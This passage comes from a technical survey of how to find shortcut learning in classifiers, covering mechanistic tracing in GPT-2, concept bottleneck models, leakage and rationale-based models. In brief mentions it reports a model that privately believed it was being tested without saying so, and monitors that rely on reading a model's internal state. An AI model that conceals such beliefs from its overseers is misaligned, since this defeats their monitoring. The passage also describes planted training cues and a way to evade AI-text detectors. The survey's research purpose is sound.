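TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept, such as stripes. It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty model, and only when they knew there might be a problem. Without a warning, explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3, a neutral answer, but influential training examples lowered the normal model's rating by just as much.

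The results carry over to text only in part. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and warned that their findings might not generalize to other kinds of data. Text has no blurred backgrounds, and a classifier's input consists of distinct words that a person can read. However, some textual cues are just as diffuse, such as the length of a hypothesis, the number of words it shares with the premise or the style of a language model. A developer also has to recognize that a highlighted word is a problem. A hospital's name highlighted in an X-ray would look suspicious, but "outdoors" is easier to miss because it looks like a good reason to label a hypothesis about animals in a field as entailment.

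In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They first showed a weakness in Adebayo and colleagues' measurements. On the test for known cues, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965, almost as high as ideal heatmaps, which scored 1.0.

They instead replaced the human viewer with a second classifier, which predicts from an explanation whether it came from a faulty model. An accuracy of 50% means that the classifier did no better than guessing. For each of three planted cues, a square, a stripe and visual noise, they trained 100 faulty and 100 normal models on simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the remaining 30 of each kind.

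It did better than chance with every kind of explanation. On one dataset, it identified faulty models from their heatmaps at least 98% of the time, even when the image lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class. A person saw nothing unusual in these heatmaps. On the other dataset, its accuracy with heatmaps was 72–83% overall.

This is good evidence that an explanation can contain information about a shortcut even when people fail to find it. But it doesn't solve the developer's problem, because the second classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the fault it was meant to detect, and anyone who can train 70 such models already knows the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues used the result to argue for new techniques that would extract the hidden information. The person who needs the explanation would then depend on another classifier whose output comes without reasons.

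### Following a name through GPT-2

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the algorithm a network has learned. It could go beyond highlights by showing what happens to a cue inside the network. Eshuijs and colleagues used it to trace a shortcut in GPT-2. They planted actors' names in film reviews, with a "good" actor appearing only in positive reviews and a "bad" actor only in negative ones. The names were in about 0.3% of the 24,862 training reviews. The model read a shortened review and answered A for negative or B for positive.

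With the original names in place, it was right about 84.1% of positive reviews and 69.9% of negative ones. When the researchers put the bad actor into positive reviews, accuracy fell to 54.3%. With the good actor in negative reviews, it fell to 33.4%. The average cost of a misleading name was

½ × [(84.1 − 54.3) + (69.9 − 33.4)] ≈ 33 points

When 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, the loss in accuracy rose to 72 points, and the model got almost every review with a misleading name wrong. The cue was still powerful, although it was far rarer than the shortcuts Bastings and colleagues had planted.

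To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers used path patching, which requires three runs. They ran the model on a review with the bad actor, then on the same review with a neutral name of the same length, and stored the internal results of the second run. Then they repeated the first run but replaced the output of one component with the stored one. If the answer moved away from "negative", that component had carried part of the actor's influence. They measured the movement by the logit difference

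LD(z) = z · (W_A − W_B)

where z is an internal vector and W_A and W_B are the weights that turn it into scores for the two answers.

Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads (attention operations that run in parallel within a layer) in late layers, and one head had a far larger effect than the others. These heads attended more to the planted name than to a neutral one, and passed on information that favoured one answer. Much of that information came from the feed-forward unit in the first layer, at the position of the name. Together, these findings describe a mechanism in which an early layer retrieves information about the name and a few late heads copy it to the position where the model gives its answer.

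The account is incomplete. To test it, the researchers gave the model reviews with neutral names but inserted the activations from the bad actor's name along the path they had identified. This reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, so the rest must have travelled through other parts of the network.

With the late heads switched off, a misleading name lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, and accuracy on reviews with their original names changed by less than a point. Most of the remaining drop was in negative reviews with the good actor, where accuracy was still 11 points lower than with the original names. Few highlights could have supported such a precise repair, which required no new training data. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that later heads can compensate for disabled ones.

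They also turned the finding into a salience method that they call head-based token attribution. It first selects heads whose output strongly favours one answer, then gives each word the score

Σ (attention to the word) × LD(what the head would copy from it)

with the sum running over the selected heads. An attention weight only shows how much a head takes from a position. Multiplying it by the effect on the answer ensures that a word with a high weight gets a low score if what the head copies from it is irrelevant to the label. The method was about as good as LIME at ranking planted names above neutral ones, and it separated the two groups of scores more widely. It needs a single run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME.

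This works well for names because GPT-2 reads from left to right and can store a prediction at the actor's name before processing the rest of the sentence. If it uses the whole sentence, the evidence may accumulate at the final full stop, which the method would highlight instead. BERT, which reads in both directions, might process a name quite differently. Path patching also required the researchers to know that names were the cue, because they had to replace the names with neutral ones. They had planted this shortcut themselves, and one that nobody suspects would be harder to explain.

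### Looking for shortcuts in the weights

BEE, a method from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, is meant to list possible shortcuts without needing examples on which they fail. It starts with a frozen pretrained network that represents both the inputs and ordinary words as vectors in the same space. A single linear layer on top has a weight vector w_k for each class k. Each w_k starts as the vector for the class's name, so any change during training shows what else helped the layer fit the training data.

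After training, the researchers take a long list of concepts, remove those that belong to the definition of a class, and compare the rest with the weights. The score of a concept c with the vector v(c) is

spur(k, c) = cos(w_k, v(c)) − max_{j≠k} cos(w_j, v(c))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights for "woodpecker" have a cosine similarity of 0.30 with the concept "forest", and the weights for every other class have at most 0.12. The score is the difference, 0.18, and "forest" is a candidate shortcut. The researchers can then test it with a counterexample. In several pictures from ImageNet, a large image collection, adding an object associated with a suspicious concept changed the prediction, although the original object was still clearly visible.

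This partly solves the problem that Adebayo and colleagues identified, because nobody has to think of the shortcut first. However, a word on the list has to be able to describe the shortcut, which would exclude word overlap. Someone also has to decide which concepts a class may legitimately depend on. For example, whether a film review classifier may use a numerical rating in the review depends on the classifier's purpose.

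BEE's biggest limitation for explaining end-to-end fine-tuning is that it relies on a frozen network. It works because the word vectors keep their meaning while the last layer changes. If training adjusts all the weights, the vectors for "forest" and "woodpecker" may change too, and comparing them with the last layer becomes less informative. The method is therefore better suited to finding which shortcuts a dataset contains than to explaining how a fully fine-tuned classifier uses them.

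### How far complete explanations have got

A complete description of a classifier's mechanism would make much of this unnecessary, because people could read the decision rule directly. The teams that have tried hardest to produce such descriptions for large language models have become less ambitious. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure success on practical tasks.

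Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these work together. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that this work has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes.

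Not everyone has become more pessimistic about full explanations. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons already have a recognizable function. In a preliminary study of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90% of the units examined had one main function, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. By contrast, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023.

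Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak responses are included. If the hypothesis is right, researchers could study a classifier's own neurons without first training another network to untangle them. They would still have to determine which neurons produced a particular decision and how those neurons interacted. Eshuijs and colleagues identified the important heads in GPT-2 and described what those heads did, but could not account for 31–43% of the effect.

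Several newer tools translate parts of a model's internal state into words without explaining the whole mechanism. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a linear map for each layer that reads out the concepts represented there. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate results in a model's reasoning better than earlier lenses did. For example, if a model has to name the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, such a tool might show whether "France" appears before it answers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

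In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal vector in words, and another to reconstruct the vector from that description. The second copy can't reconstruct the vector well if the description leaves out too much, so training rewards informative descriptions. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

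This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful or even readable. The two copies could in principle learn wording that helps the reconstruction but means something else to a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their findings with other methods, such as changing the prompt. As with the probes of fine-tuned BERT models, finding information in a vector doesn't show that the decision depends on it.

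According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is turning out to be feasible. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If a translation indicated that a classifier relied on the word "not", a reader would still have to edit the input sentence and rerun the classifier to be sure.

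## Decisions made through human-readable concepts

A developer can avoid some of the difficulty of explaining a finished classifier by building one with an inspectable intermediate representation, which has to meet four conditions:

1. A person can read it.
2. The decision depends on nothing else.
3. Each part means what its label says.
4. Editing it changes the decision accordingly.

BERT's final vector determines the label, but people can't read it. The reasons a chatbot gives after choosing a label are readable, but the label may not depend on them. The other two conditions are easier to overlook. If a number called "good service" responds to something other than service, a person who corrects it can't predict the result, even if the number is readable and the label depends on it.

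### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that people should use models that are interpretable from the start whenever the consequences are serious. An explanation computed afterwards can't be completely faithful to the model, because it would then be equivalent to the model and could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong about the model in the other 10% of cases, and the person relying on it doesn't know which ones.

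An approximation can also predict a model's answers well while using different information. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organization ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin objected that the approximation could give weight to race even if COMPAS used only age and criminal history, because both are correlated with race.

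Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are less accurate, and points out that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped much more because they let the team find mistakes in the data.

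These examples don't settle the matter for text, because age and number of past crimes are already meaningful features, and Rudin makes the claim mainly for data of that kind. The significance of a word like "amazing" depends on the words around it. In tests by Dugan and colleagues, a detector of AI-written text that used more than 930 readable features, such as punctuation and parts of speech, had an F1 score of 77.9, while a fine-tuned language model scored 98.0. (F1 combines false alarms and missed cases into one score, with a maximum of 100.) For Rudin's argument to apply to text, someone first has to turn the text into more useful features that are still readable.

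### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, proposed training a network to compute such features. Their training data contained concept annotations as well as labels, such as whether a knee x-ray shows bone spurs. A network g turns the input x into concept scores, and a second function computes the label from those scores alone. In the simplest version,

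c = g(x)

p = softmax(Wc + b)

This is BERT's output layer with named scores in place of the vector h.

The two parts can be trained in three ways. In independent training, g learns to predict the annotations, while the output layer learns from the annotations themselves. In sequential training, the output layer learns from g's predictions instead. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

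L_label + λ Σⱼ L_concept,j

where λ determines how much the concepts matter compared with the label.

This example uses invented numbers. A restaurant-review classifier receives the review "Wonderful service, if you like waiting an hour for cold soup. At least it was cheap." It misses the sarcasm and gives the concept "good service" a score of 0.9. The weights are for the positive label, and the negative label's score is fixed at zero.

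| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good food | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Good service | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Fair prices | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Mentions a birthday | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a bias of −3, the total is 0.9, and softmax turns this into a probability of 0.71 that the review is positive. A person who reads the table can see which judgement is wrong and change its value from 0.9 to 0. The total then falls to −1.8 and the probability to 0.14, so the corrected label is negative.

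Suppose that people in the training data mostly celebrated birthdays at restaurants they liked, and that training produced weights of 2, 2, 1 and 4. A review of a birthday dinner with bad food, bad service and high prices gets a total of 4 − 3 = 1, so its probability of being positive is 0.73. The shortcut is easy to see because the largest weight belongs to a concept that has nothing to do with restaurant quality. Setting that weight to zero lowers the probability to 0.05. The developer can find this shortcut without suspecting it in advance, but only if birthdays are on the list of concepts.

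Koh and colleagues tested the idea on images. With ten concepts, the joint model graded arthritis in knee x-rays slightly better than an end-to-end network, with an average error of 0.418 instead of 0.441 on a four-level scale. On bird identification, a joint model with 112 concepts misidentified 19.9% of birds, compared with 17.5% for an end-to-end network. Independent training, which enforces the concepts more strictly, raised that error to 24.0%.

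### Concept models for text

Annotating hundreds of thousands of texts with concepts by hand would be very expensive. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT list concepts for each class, for a total of 208 to 476 per dataset. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, then scored how well each training text matched each concept. The researchers trained RoBERTa to reproduce these scores, and trained a linear layer to predict the label from the scores using as few concepts as possible.

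*Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) introduced CT-CBM, a method that uses a smaller language model to find the topics of each text and groups these into concepts. It adds concepts gradually, favouring those that are important to an existing classifier and easy to detect in its vectors. During training, a second path carries whatever the concepts miss. The researchers remove this path when the classifier does about as well without it. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) later compared a version of CT-CBM with end-to-end models.

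Gated Concept Adapters, by Ranjbar and colleagues, are small modules attached to several layers of a Transformer. The output layer receives only the modules' concept scores, but the Transformer's vectors still pass from layer to layer as usual, so the scores aren't a strict bottleneck. During training, the scores come to respond to whatever helps predict the labels, rather than to concepts chosen in advance. Language models then name the concepts from the words that activate them.

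| Concept model | Task | Concept model's score | End-to-end model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Film-review sentences (SST2) | 94.1 | 94.6 |
| Sun and colleagues | Yelp reviews | 98.1 | 97.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | News topics (AG News) | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | Encyclopedia categories (DBpedia) | 99.3 | 99.2 |
| CT-CBM, tested by Moreau and colleagues | AG News | 91.0 | 90.6 |
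| CT-CBM, tested by Moreau and colleagues | DBpedia | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | AG News | 94.4 | 94.8 |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | Toxic comments (F1) | 70.8 | 71.6 |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | 28 emotions (F1, averaged over emotions) | 45.9 | 52.3 |

Scores are accuracies in per cent unless noted otherwise. The concept model did about as well as the end-to-end one on most of these tasks, but most of them are easy to solve with concepts, because a concept like "software" is almost enough to identify the news topic. On the 28 emotions, where the classes overlap, the concept model scored more than six points lower, mostly because of the rare emotions. When Ranjbar and colleagues instead added the concept modules to a network that had already been fine-tuned on the task and then frozen, the gap shrank to 1.4 points.

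Much of the evidence for shortcuts comes from NLI, which is not among these tasks. A list of topics and qualities can record that a sentence mentions a doctor, an actor and a payment, but not who paid whom.

Ranjbar and colleagues also tested whether the output layer relied on the concepts it seemed to rely on. Removing the ten scores that most supported an emotion lowered its probability by 0.28 on average, while removing ten at random lowered it by 0.001. The scores therefore matter to the decision, but as the researchers point out, this doesn't show that each score measures the concept it is named after.

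They then trained a small set of multipliers on the concept scores to make the toxicity classifier less sensitive to mentions of identity groups. The average change in toxicity score when one group was swapped for another fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while F1 dropped by about one point. This repair is useful, but the procedure never used the concepts' names, so it is not evidence that being able to read the concepts helps.

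Other designs satisfy the second condition less fully. The method in *Self-supervised Interpretable Concept-based Models for Text Classification* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2024) takes concept labels from a large language model and produces a readable rule for each text, such as "good food and good service mean a good restaurant". Its accuracy was comparable to that of end-to-end models, but a neural network chooses the rule for each text using vectors that nobody can read. The network could choose a lenient rule whenever a review mentions a birthday, and the rule would still look reasonable.

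Concept models may also be useful when training data is scarce. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) classified texts by their similarity to concepts. They reported that training on as few as ten examples gave results comparable to those of large language models.

### Finding a detector's shortcuts by reading its features

The best evidence that readable features can expose unsuspected shortcuts in text comes from Dugan and colleagues. They built a detector of AI-written text from the features of sparse autoencoders, the tool that Chopra used to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. A language model wrote a short description of each feature based on passages that activated it. To test the description, the model then used it to predict how strongly other passages would activate the feature. The researchers trained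 a linear classifier on only the features whose predicted and actual activations had a correlation above 0.7.

One version used features of a language model that the researchers had already fine-tuned to detect AI text, and another used features of the same model before any fine-tuning.

| Detector | F1 on familiar kinds of text | F1 on unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation, grammar and similar features | 77.9 | 72.0 |
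| Fine-tuned model | 98.0 | 75.2 |
| Readable features of the fine-tuned model | 96.8 | 75.4 |
| Readable features of the original model | 91.0 | 92.2 |

Using readable features therefore reduces accuracy only slightly on familiar text. On unfamiliar text, the original model's features performed far better than the fine-tuned model, as one would expect if fine-tuning had made the model depend on peculiarities of the training data. But the researchers also found that some of these features track the kind of document, such as HTML code or software-licence text, so their advantage may not come entirely from better evidence.

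Every version of the detectors trained to spot AI-written text in academic peer reviews was almost perfect, which made the researchers suspicious. Reading the most influential features showed why the detectors did so well. One feature responded to double colons after bold section headings, which occurred in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Another responded to a closing bracket followed by a full stop, which occurred in 45,779 reviews by people and 30 by AI.

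Nobody had to plant these cues or guess them in advance. Whether they are shortcuts depends on the purpose. Dugan and colleagues note that a formatting habit AI models show in every context could be legitimate evidence. But an unusual colon would be poor grounds for accusing a reviewer if it only reflects how the reviews were generated for this dataset.

The descriptions are often less exact than they look. If a feature responds to "Tom" only after "Hello", and the data contains no other uses of "Tom", the language model will probably describe the feature as responding to "Tom", and the check will not catch the mistake. In an informal test, about half of the descriptions matched their features almost perfectly, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

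For a more direct test, the researchers asked a language model to rewrite the texts, removing one described feature at a time, and compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's estimated importance. The two correlated at 0.80–0.81 for peer reviews, but only at 0.41–0.62 for more varied text. In another test, a plain request to make AI text sound human changed the detector's answer in at most 8.7% of cases, while three rounds of rewriting with the list of active features changed it in 60–100%. This suggests that the list covers much of what the detector relies on, which also makes it useful to anyone trying to avoid detection.

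### Leakage

The fourth premise of the argument for readable steps is that the steps separate shortcuts from the intended ability. This premise fails if a concept score carries information about the label beyond what the concept's name describes, a problem known as leakage.

Suppose a review classifier has a single concept, "mentions the food", and every review in the data does mention the food. The true value is always 1, so it says nothing about whether a review is positive. But the network gives the concept a score of 0.98 for positive reviews and 0.94 for negative ones, and the output layer has a weight of 100 and a bias of −96:

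- positive review: 100 × 0.98 − 96 = 2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.88
- negative review: 100 × 0.94 − 96 = −2, so the probability of "positive" is 0.12

The classifier gets every review right, but a person reading the scores would see only a confident and correct "yes". If that person correctly rounds the 0.94 up to 1, because the review does mention the food, the total becomes 4 and the classifier calls a negative review positive with a probability of 0.98.

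Joint training encourages this because, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the trick reduces the label loss from 0.69 to 0.13 while raising the concept loss from 0 to only 0.04.

Separate training doesn't prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits to judge whether each was a 4 and whether it was a 5. The pictures included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. They then froze this network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the first network's two scores. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores depend on how much a picture resembles a 4 or a 5, and this differs between, say, a 9 and a 2.

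Leakage gets worse when an important concept is missing. In an artificial dataset, Mahinpei and colleagues made the label depend on three independent concepts but gave a jointly trained model only two of them. The model separated the classes almost perfectly, scoring 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The true values of the two concepts would have allowed only 0.875, so the model's concept scores must have carried information about the third.

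Leakage can be measured by comparing the predicted scores with the true concept values. The measure that Moreau and colleagues use is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the initial uncertainty about the label y. In the food example, the true concept c gives no information about y, but the predicted score ĉ determines it completely, so leakage is 1.

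CT-CBM's average leakage was 0.24 on AG News and 0.45 on DBpedia. Moreau and colleagues built another model that adds a leakage penalty to the training loss and uses a more flexible output layer, so that its predictions rely less on information hidden in the concept scores. Its leakage was 0.005 on AG News and 0.003 on DBpedia, with accuracies of 90.6% and 99.2%. On news articles with pictures, replacing predicted concept scores with the reference values improved this model's accuracy but lowered CT-CBM's, as the edit in the food example did.

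This is encouraging evidence that a concept model for topics can have little leakage without losing much accuracy, but the reference values came from embedding models rather than human judgements of what the texts contain. The formula is also applied to one concept at a time. If two scores revealed the label only in combination, like the code words that Feng and colleagues added to premises and hypotheses, the measure would be zero for both. The study also contains at least one numerical inconsistency, since it reports that its additions improved CT-CBM's accuracy on DBpedia by 8.7%, which is impossible if that accuracy was already 99.3%.

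The strong results of Sun and colleagues also depend on using each text's label to adjust its concept scores. Before training, they set a text's score to zero for every concept that ChatGPT had listed under a different class. For example, a business article about the sale of a football club would get zero for a concept about football if that concept belonged to the sports class. The network therefore learns to output the concepts of the class it predicts, so the class is mostly determined before the final layer. This "correction" raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points. Without it, the model was between 0.9 and 5.0 points less accurate than the end-to-end one.

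A simple remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the label. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that, on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, unrounded scores allowed high accuracy and rounding reduced it to the expected level of about 50%. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that a bottleneck with separate training and binary concepts has no leakage by definition.

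The pattern of a network's errors can carry information about the label. If a network wrongly answers "yes" to "good service" mainly in positive reviews, its answers predict the label better than the true ones would. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digits. A classifier with 200 binary concepts has 200 bits available, far more than the one bit needed to choose between two labels. Training the parts separately can also reduce accuracy. In tests by Moreau and colleagues, it gave 86.6% accuracy on AG News, four points below the end-to-end model.

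### Is some leakage worth having?

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a classifier that has no concept for scales will struggle to recognize reptiles unless it can use other information from the input. On this view, leakage is benign if the extra information is kept separate from the part of a score that people edit, so that corrections still work.

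The main experiment used bird photos and only 22 concepts. A bottleneck without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, and a model with 500 additional, unnamed scores identified 73.3%. The second model's accuracy still improved when people's concept annotations replaced its concept predictions, but only if it had been trained to predict the label with the true concepts filled in. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted inputs, about as many as two bottlenecks that differed only in their random starting values.

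These results show that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, so leakage doesn't always violate the fourth condition. Espinosa Zarlenga is right that a partial explanation may be worth more than a complete explanation of a much worse classifier. But the model fails the second condition, and the 26-point difference in accuracy indicates how much of its performance the named concepts don't explain. Any of the 500 other scores could contain a shortcut. The paper sets this problem aside on the grounds that shortcuts affect all neural networks, but it is the main problem for someone who wants readable steps in order to find shortcuts.

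### Shortcuts in the concepts themselves

Even without leakage, the step from text to concepts is usually another neural network trained on labels, with no readable intermediate steps. Its judgement that a review describes good service is therefore hard to explain for the same reasons as any other classifier's decision. If most reviews that describe good service contain the word "friendly", the network may learn to use that word as a shortcut. It could then give a high score for good service to "The other diners were friendly, but our waiter ignored us." The final label could be wrong as a result, even though the concept score is readable and the output layer uses it properly.

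Image models show evidence of this problem. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) examined which parts of an image influenced each concept score. According to Espinosa Zarlenga's summary of the findings, a network can predict a concept accurately while relying on features that don't belong to it. Koh and colleagues had already warned that high concept accuracy may be misleading if the validation data contains the same accidental correlations as the training data.

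One reply is that the hidden part of the decision is now smaller and easier to check. A restaurant owner who disputes a negative label can compare "good service: no" with the review and point to a sentence that contradicts it, without knowing how the network reached that answer. A developer can also write counterexamples more easily for a narrow question like this than for the overall verdict. This reply is convincing for concepts that readers can judge from the text, but less so for a feature whose description is too broad. It also requires someone to check every concept that matters.

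Another reply is to use a general language model to judge the concepts, as De Santis and colleagues do. Such a model hasn't been trained on the dataset's labels, but it is just as opaque as a fine-tuned one, and current language models also rely on shortcuts.

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) offer a more practical answer, which is to have people remove a shortcut from the list of concepts and retrain the model to do without it. They tested this on bird photos in which waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Six people reviewed the concepts that two kinds of model had learned and marked those that seemed irrelevant, such as "harbor" and "forest".

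Just deleting these concepts may not help, because other concepts can carry the same information or the model may have little else to rely on. Ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back through different concepts. In one model, "water" and "bamboo" replaced the deleted backgrounds.

Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to decide which training examples deserve more weight. It scores every photo for those concepts, then makes a second copy of the data in which the labels are shuffled, so that background and species are no longer related. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a given combination of scores and label comes from the shuffled copy, and the photo gets the weight

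u = η / (1 − η)

Suppose half of the photos show waterbirds, half have water in the background, and 95% of waterbirds appear against water. Photos of waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data and 25% of the shuffled data, so each has a weight of 25 / 47.5, or about 0.5. A photo of a waterbird on land has a weight of 25 / 2.5, or 10. CBDebug also alters some ordinary photos by mixing in pictures of the unwanted concepts.

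The table gives the accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background each model found hardest.

| Method | Concepts shown as image patches | Concepts named in words |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

CBDebug improved both models, although the second model's results varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Readable concepts had an advantage in this experiment over debiasing methods that need a named shortcut, because people could find the shortcut by reading a list. But Enouen and Galhotra tested only images and chose datasets with known shortcuts that were easy to recognize as concepts.

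For the model with named concepts, they also retrained only the output layer, leaving the network that computes the concept scores unchanged. This can stop a classifier from relying on "harbor", but it can't repair a "good service" score that depends on the word "friendly", because no one reading the list of concepts would think to remove "good service".

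## Selected passages, written reasoning and logical forms as intermediate steps

A score of 0 for "good service" doesn't show a restaurant owner which sentence of the review it came from, and concept scores can't record who did what to whom. Some classifiers instead use a passage selected from the text, a written explanation, or a logical formula as the intermediate step. These steps have to meet the same four conditions as concept scores: people can read them, the decision depends on nothing else, each part means what it appears to mean, and editing a part changes the decision accordingly.

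### Classifying from a selected passage

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together. The first reads the whole text and selects some of its words, and the second has to predict the label from those words alone. If zᵢ is 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other, training minimizes

L_label + λ₁ Σᵢ zᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ |zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁|

The first penalty favours short selections and the second favours unbroken ones. In the review "Wonderful service, if you like waiting an hour for cold soup. At least it was cheap," the first network might select "waiting an hour for cold soup". The first penalty is then 6λ₁, because the selection has six words. The second is 2λ₂, because the selection starts once and stops once, but it could be as high as 12λ₂ if the six words were scattered.

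The second network receives only the passage, so no other words can directly affect its output. Highlights computed afterwards don't guarantee this. But the first network receives the whole review, and the words it selects can reveal the label. If it selects "the" from every positive review and "at" from every negative one, the second network will learn this code and label the reviews correctly from words that have nothing to do with the restaurant.

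Requiring longer passages doesn't solve the problem. A 100-word review contains 91 unbroken ten-word passages, so the choice of passage can carry up to log₂ 91 ≈ 6.5 bits, while a choice between two labels needs only one bit. This is another form of leakage, through the choice of passage rather than the decimals of a concept score.

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020) trained the two networks separately. They fine-tuned an ordinary classifier on whole texts, used its importance scores to select words, and then trained a new classifier on the selected words. The first classifier gets no feedback from the second, so training can't lead to a shared code between them.

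However, the first classifier may still largely determine the answer. If a review praises the food and condemns the service, and the first classifier classifies it as negative, the selected words will probably be the complaint. The complaint supports a "negative" answer from the second classifier, but there is no record of why the service outweighed the food.

Selected passages are useful for finding some shortcuts. If an NLI classifier keeps selecting only "not", a reader will notice. Like highlights, selected passages are less useful for detecting the overlap rule, which depends on the same words as a proper reading would.

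### A passage, then concepts

*Connecting Concept Layers and Rationales to Enhance Language Model Interpretability* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) combined selected passages with a concept bottleneck. Its model, CLARITY, selects about 20% of the words, turns them into concept scores between 0 and 1, and computes the label from those scores. The version built on BERT was about as accurate as an end-to-end BERT, with 90.8% against 91.0% on news topics and 79.1% against 78.9% on restaurant reviews.

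CLARITY's bottleneck can let through information from outside the selected words. The model computes the concept scores from the vectors at those words, but BERT computes those vectors from the whole text, so the vector at "soup" can contain information about "cheap". An optional connection also lets the final classifier use the text's vectors directly, bypassing the concept scores.

Bailleux and colleagues found that when the model received only the selected words, it gave the same label 88% of the time, averaged over five datasets. The label would never have changed if the model had based its decision only on the selected words and had selected the same words again.

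The concepts are also hard to interpret. They have numbers instead of names, and no term in the training loss ties them to particular meanings. The ten most active concepts were all active in exactly the same 20 examples. Concept 12 scored 0.87 or 0.88 whether the topic was food, service, ambience or noise.

The researchers then changed one concept at a time in five examples. In four of them, the probability of a positive label stayed close to 1. In the fifth, it was close to 0 whichever concept they changed. They interpret the fifth result as a reversal of the prediction, but the result would look the same if the model had already classified that text as negative before any change. They acknowledge that the concepts seem to work as a group, which may make individual concepts less interpretable. CLARITY therefore comes close to meeting the first condition for its passages, but its concepts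 fail the third and fourth.

### Explaining first, then predicting

In an explain-then-predict model, a language model first writes an explanation, such as why bad service outweighed good food. The same model or another one then chooses the label.

If the second step receives only the explanation, its decision depends on nothing else. But the explanation may already contain the answer, leaving the second step little to decide. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) describes this as an early decision by the model that writes the explanation. How that model reached its decision is as hard to explain as before. If the second step also receives the original text, it can use a shortcut in that text and ignore the explanation.

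PINTO is a system for multiple-choice questions that tries to avoid both problems. A language model with 20 billion parameters writes a separate explanation in support of each option. If the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, its explanation for "blotter" might be that blotting paper absorbs liquids like ink well. A smaller model then scores each option using the question and the explanation. Because the large model argues for every option, its explanations needn't reveal an answer chosen in advance. The researchers also keep the large model frozen so that it can't learn shortcuts from the dataset.

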